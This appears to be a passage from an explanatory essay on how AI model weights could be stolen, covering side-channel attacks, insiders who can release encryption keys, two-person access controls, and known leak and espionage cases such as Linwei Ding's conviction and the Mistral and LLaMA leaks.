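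Attackers can also extract information from a chip without opening it, because its electromagnetic emissions vary with the numbers it processes. An earlier attack, BarraCUDA, recovered the weights of an image-processing neural network from an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes that attack and demonstrates another, which recovered the text a language model was generating on a device. *Kraken* (2026) detected emissions related to a language model's weights at some distance from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU.

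Nobody has shown that this can recover hundreds of billions of weights, and doing so may never be practical. *Kraken* points out that a thief does not always need them all. If a company has adapted a public model by changing only a small set of weights, the thief can download the rest. The method therefore threatens a bank's or a hospital's adapted model sooner than it threatens the largest closed models.

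### People who can release the key

Thieves can avoid all of this work if somebody with access helps them. An employee who never sees the key may still have permission to use it. The people who could get that permission include anyone who may decrypt the weights or edit the key service's rules, the cloud account's administrators, and the cloud provider's staff if the service runs there. They also include the people who build the approved program. One of these builders could add a few lines that send the weights out, and the hardware would still correctly attest that the server was running the approved program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that others read the source code, build the program independently and check that the results match, which would make such a change much harder to hide.

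Model weights usually exist unencrypted at first, because a developer normally trains, tests and adjusts the model outside any protected area and encrypts it only when it is ready to use. Unencrypted backups may survive after that. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copies after encryption, or training inside protected hardware so that even the developer's staff never have direct access to the weights. Boak most feared an undetected penetration of the places that produced the keys, and the equivalent for a model is the company that trained it.

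The size of the file gives some protection there. If a company limits the data leaving its weight servers to 10 megabits per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days to get out, and somebody might notice in that time. A 32-byte key would take a fraction of a millisecond. A company that puts the encrypted file on a customer's server gives up this protection, because the file has already left the company's servers and only the key remains to be stolen.

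### What developers have disclosed about access

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights. Its main recommendations include keeping all copies on a limited number of controlled systems and reducing the number of people with access. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls for its strongest model at the time, including limits on outgoing data of the kind just described and a requirement that two people authorise access to weights. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which staff could know about sensitive projects, installed fingerprint checks and kept some of its technology on isolated computers.

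Neither account gives the number of people who could reach the weights, which matters even when access requires two-person approval. Suppose any two members of a group can approve access together, and each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal. In a group of 20, the chance that there are at least two such people is about 0.02 percent. In a group of 200, it is about 1.7 percent, roughly ninety times higher, because there are many more possible pairs. These are upper limits on the chance of such a theft, since the two people would still have to find each other, but Walker showed that one dishonest person can seek out others.

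Two-person approval also depends on how carefully the second person checks. A naval custodian and a witness could each see what the other was doing with a key list, but an engineer who approves a colleague's request on a screen may know little more than the reason the colleague typed.

When Anthropic tightened security in May 2025, it also amended its policy so that this level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It expected to stop most other attackers. This may have been an honest statement of what any company could do at the time, since even the NSA had no way to discover an insider like Walker. But it meant that the standard did not cover the kind of person who caused the Navy's loss.

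### Insider cases and leaks so far

The clearest criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models, while he was secretly involved with companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

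Ding, like Walker with his photographs, took copies and left the originals in place. According to the indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. Google's monitoring did not at first identify the PDFs as company files. He also had a colleague scan his badge at an American office while he was in China. This method would be impractical for a terabyte of weights, but it would work for a key, which fits on one line.

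Ding took designs and software, not model weights. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer over similar material, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI. The lawsuit alone does not prove that he did, and companies that compete for staff have other reasons to sue.

Some closed or restricted weights have leaked. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools, confirmed that someone had broken into its code repositories, and copies of its image models were soon circulating online. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. No developer is publicly known to have had the weights of a leading closed model stolen, but such a theft could have happened without becoming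 public, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state that had obtained a model would have little reason to publish it.

The closest case to the theft of encrypted weights from other people's machines involves the French developer Mistral. In January 2024 an unidentified model of surprising quality appeared on the internet. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. The customer had the model legitimately, and the employee needed no special equipment to copy it. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, which may help a developer identify which customer's copy leaked, but only after the weights are public.
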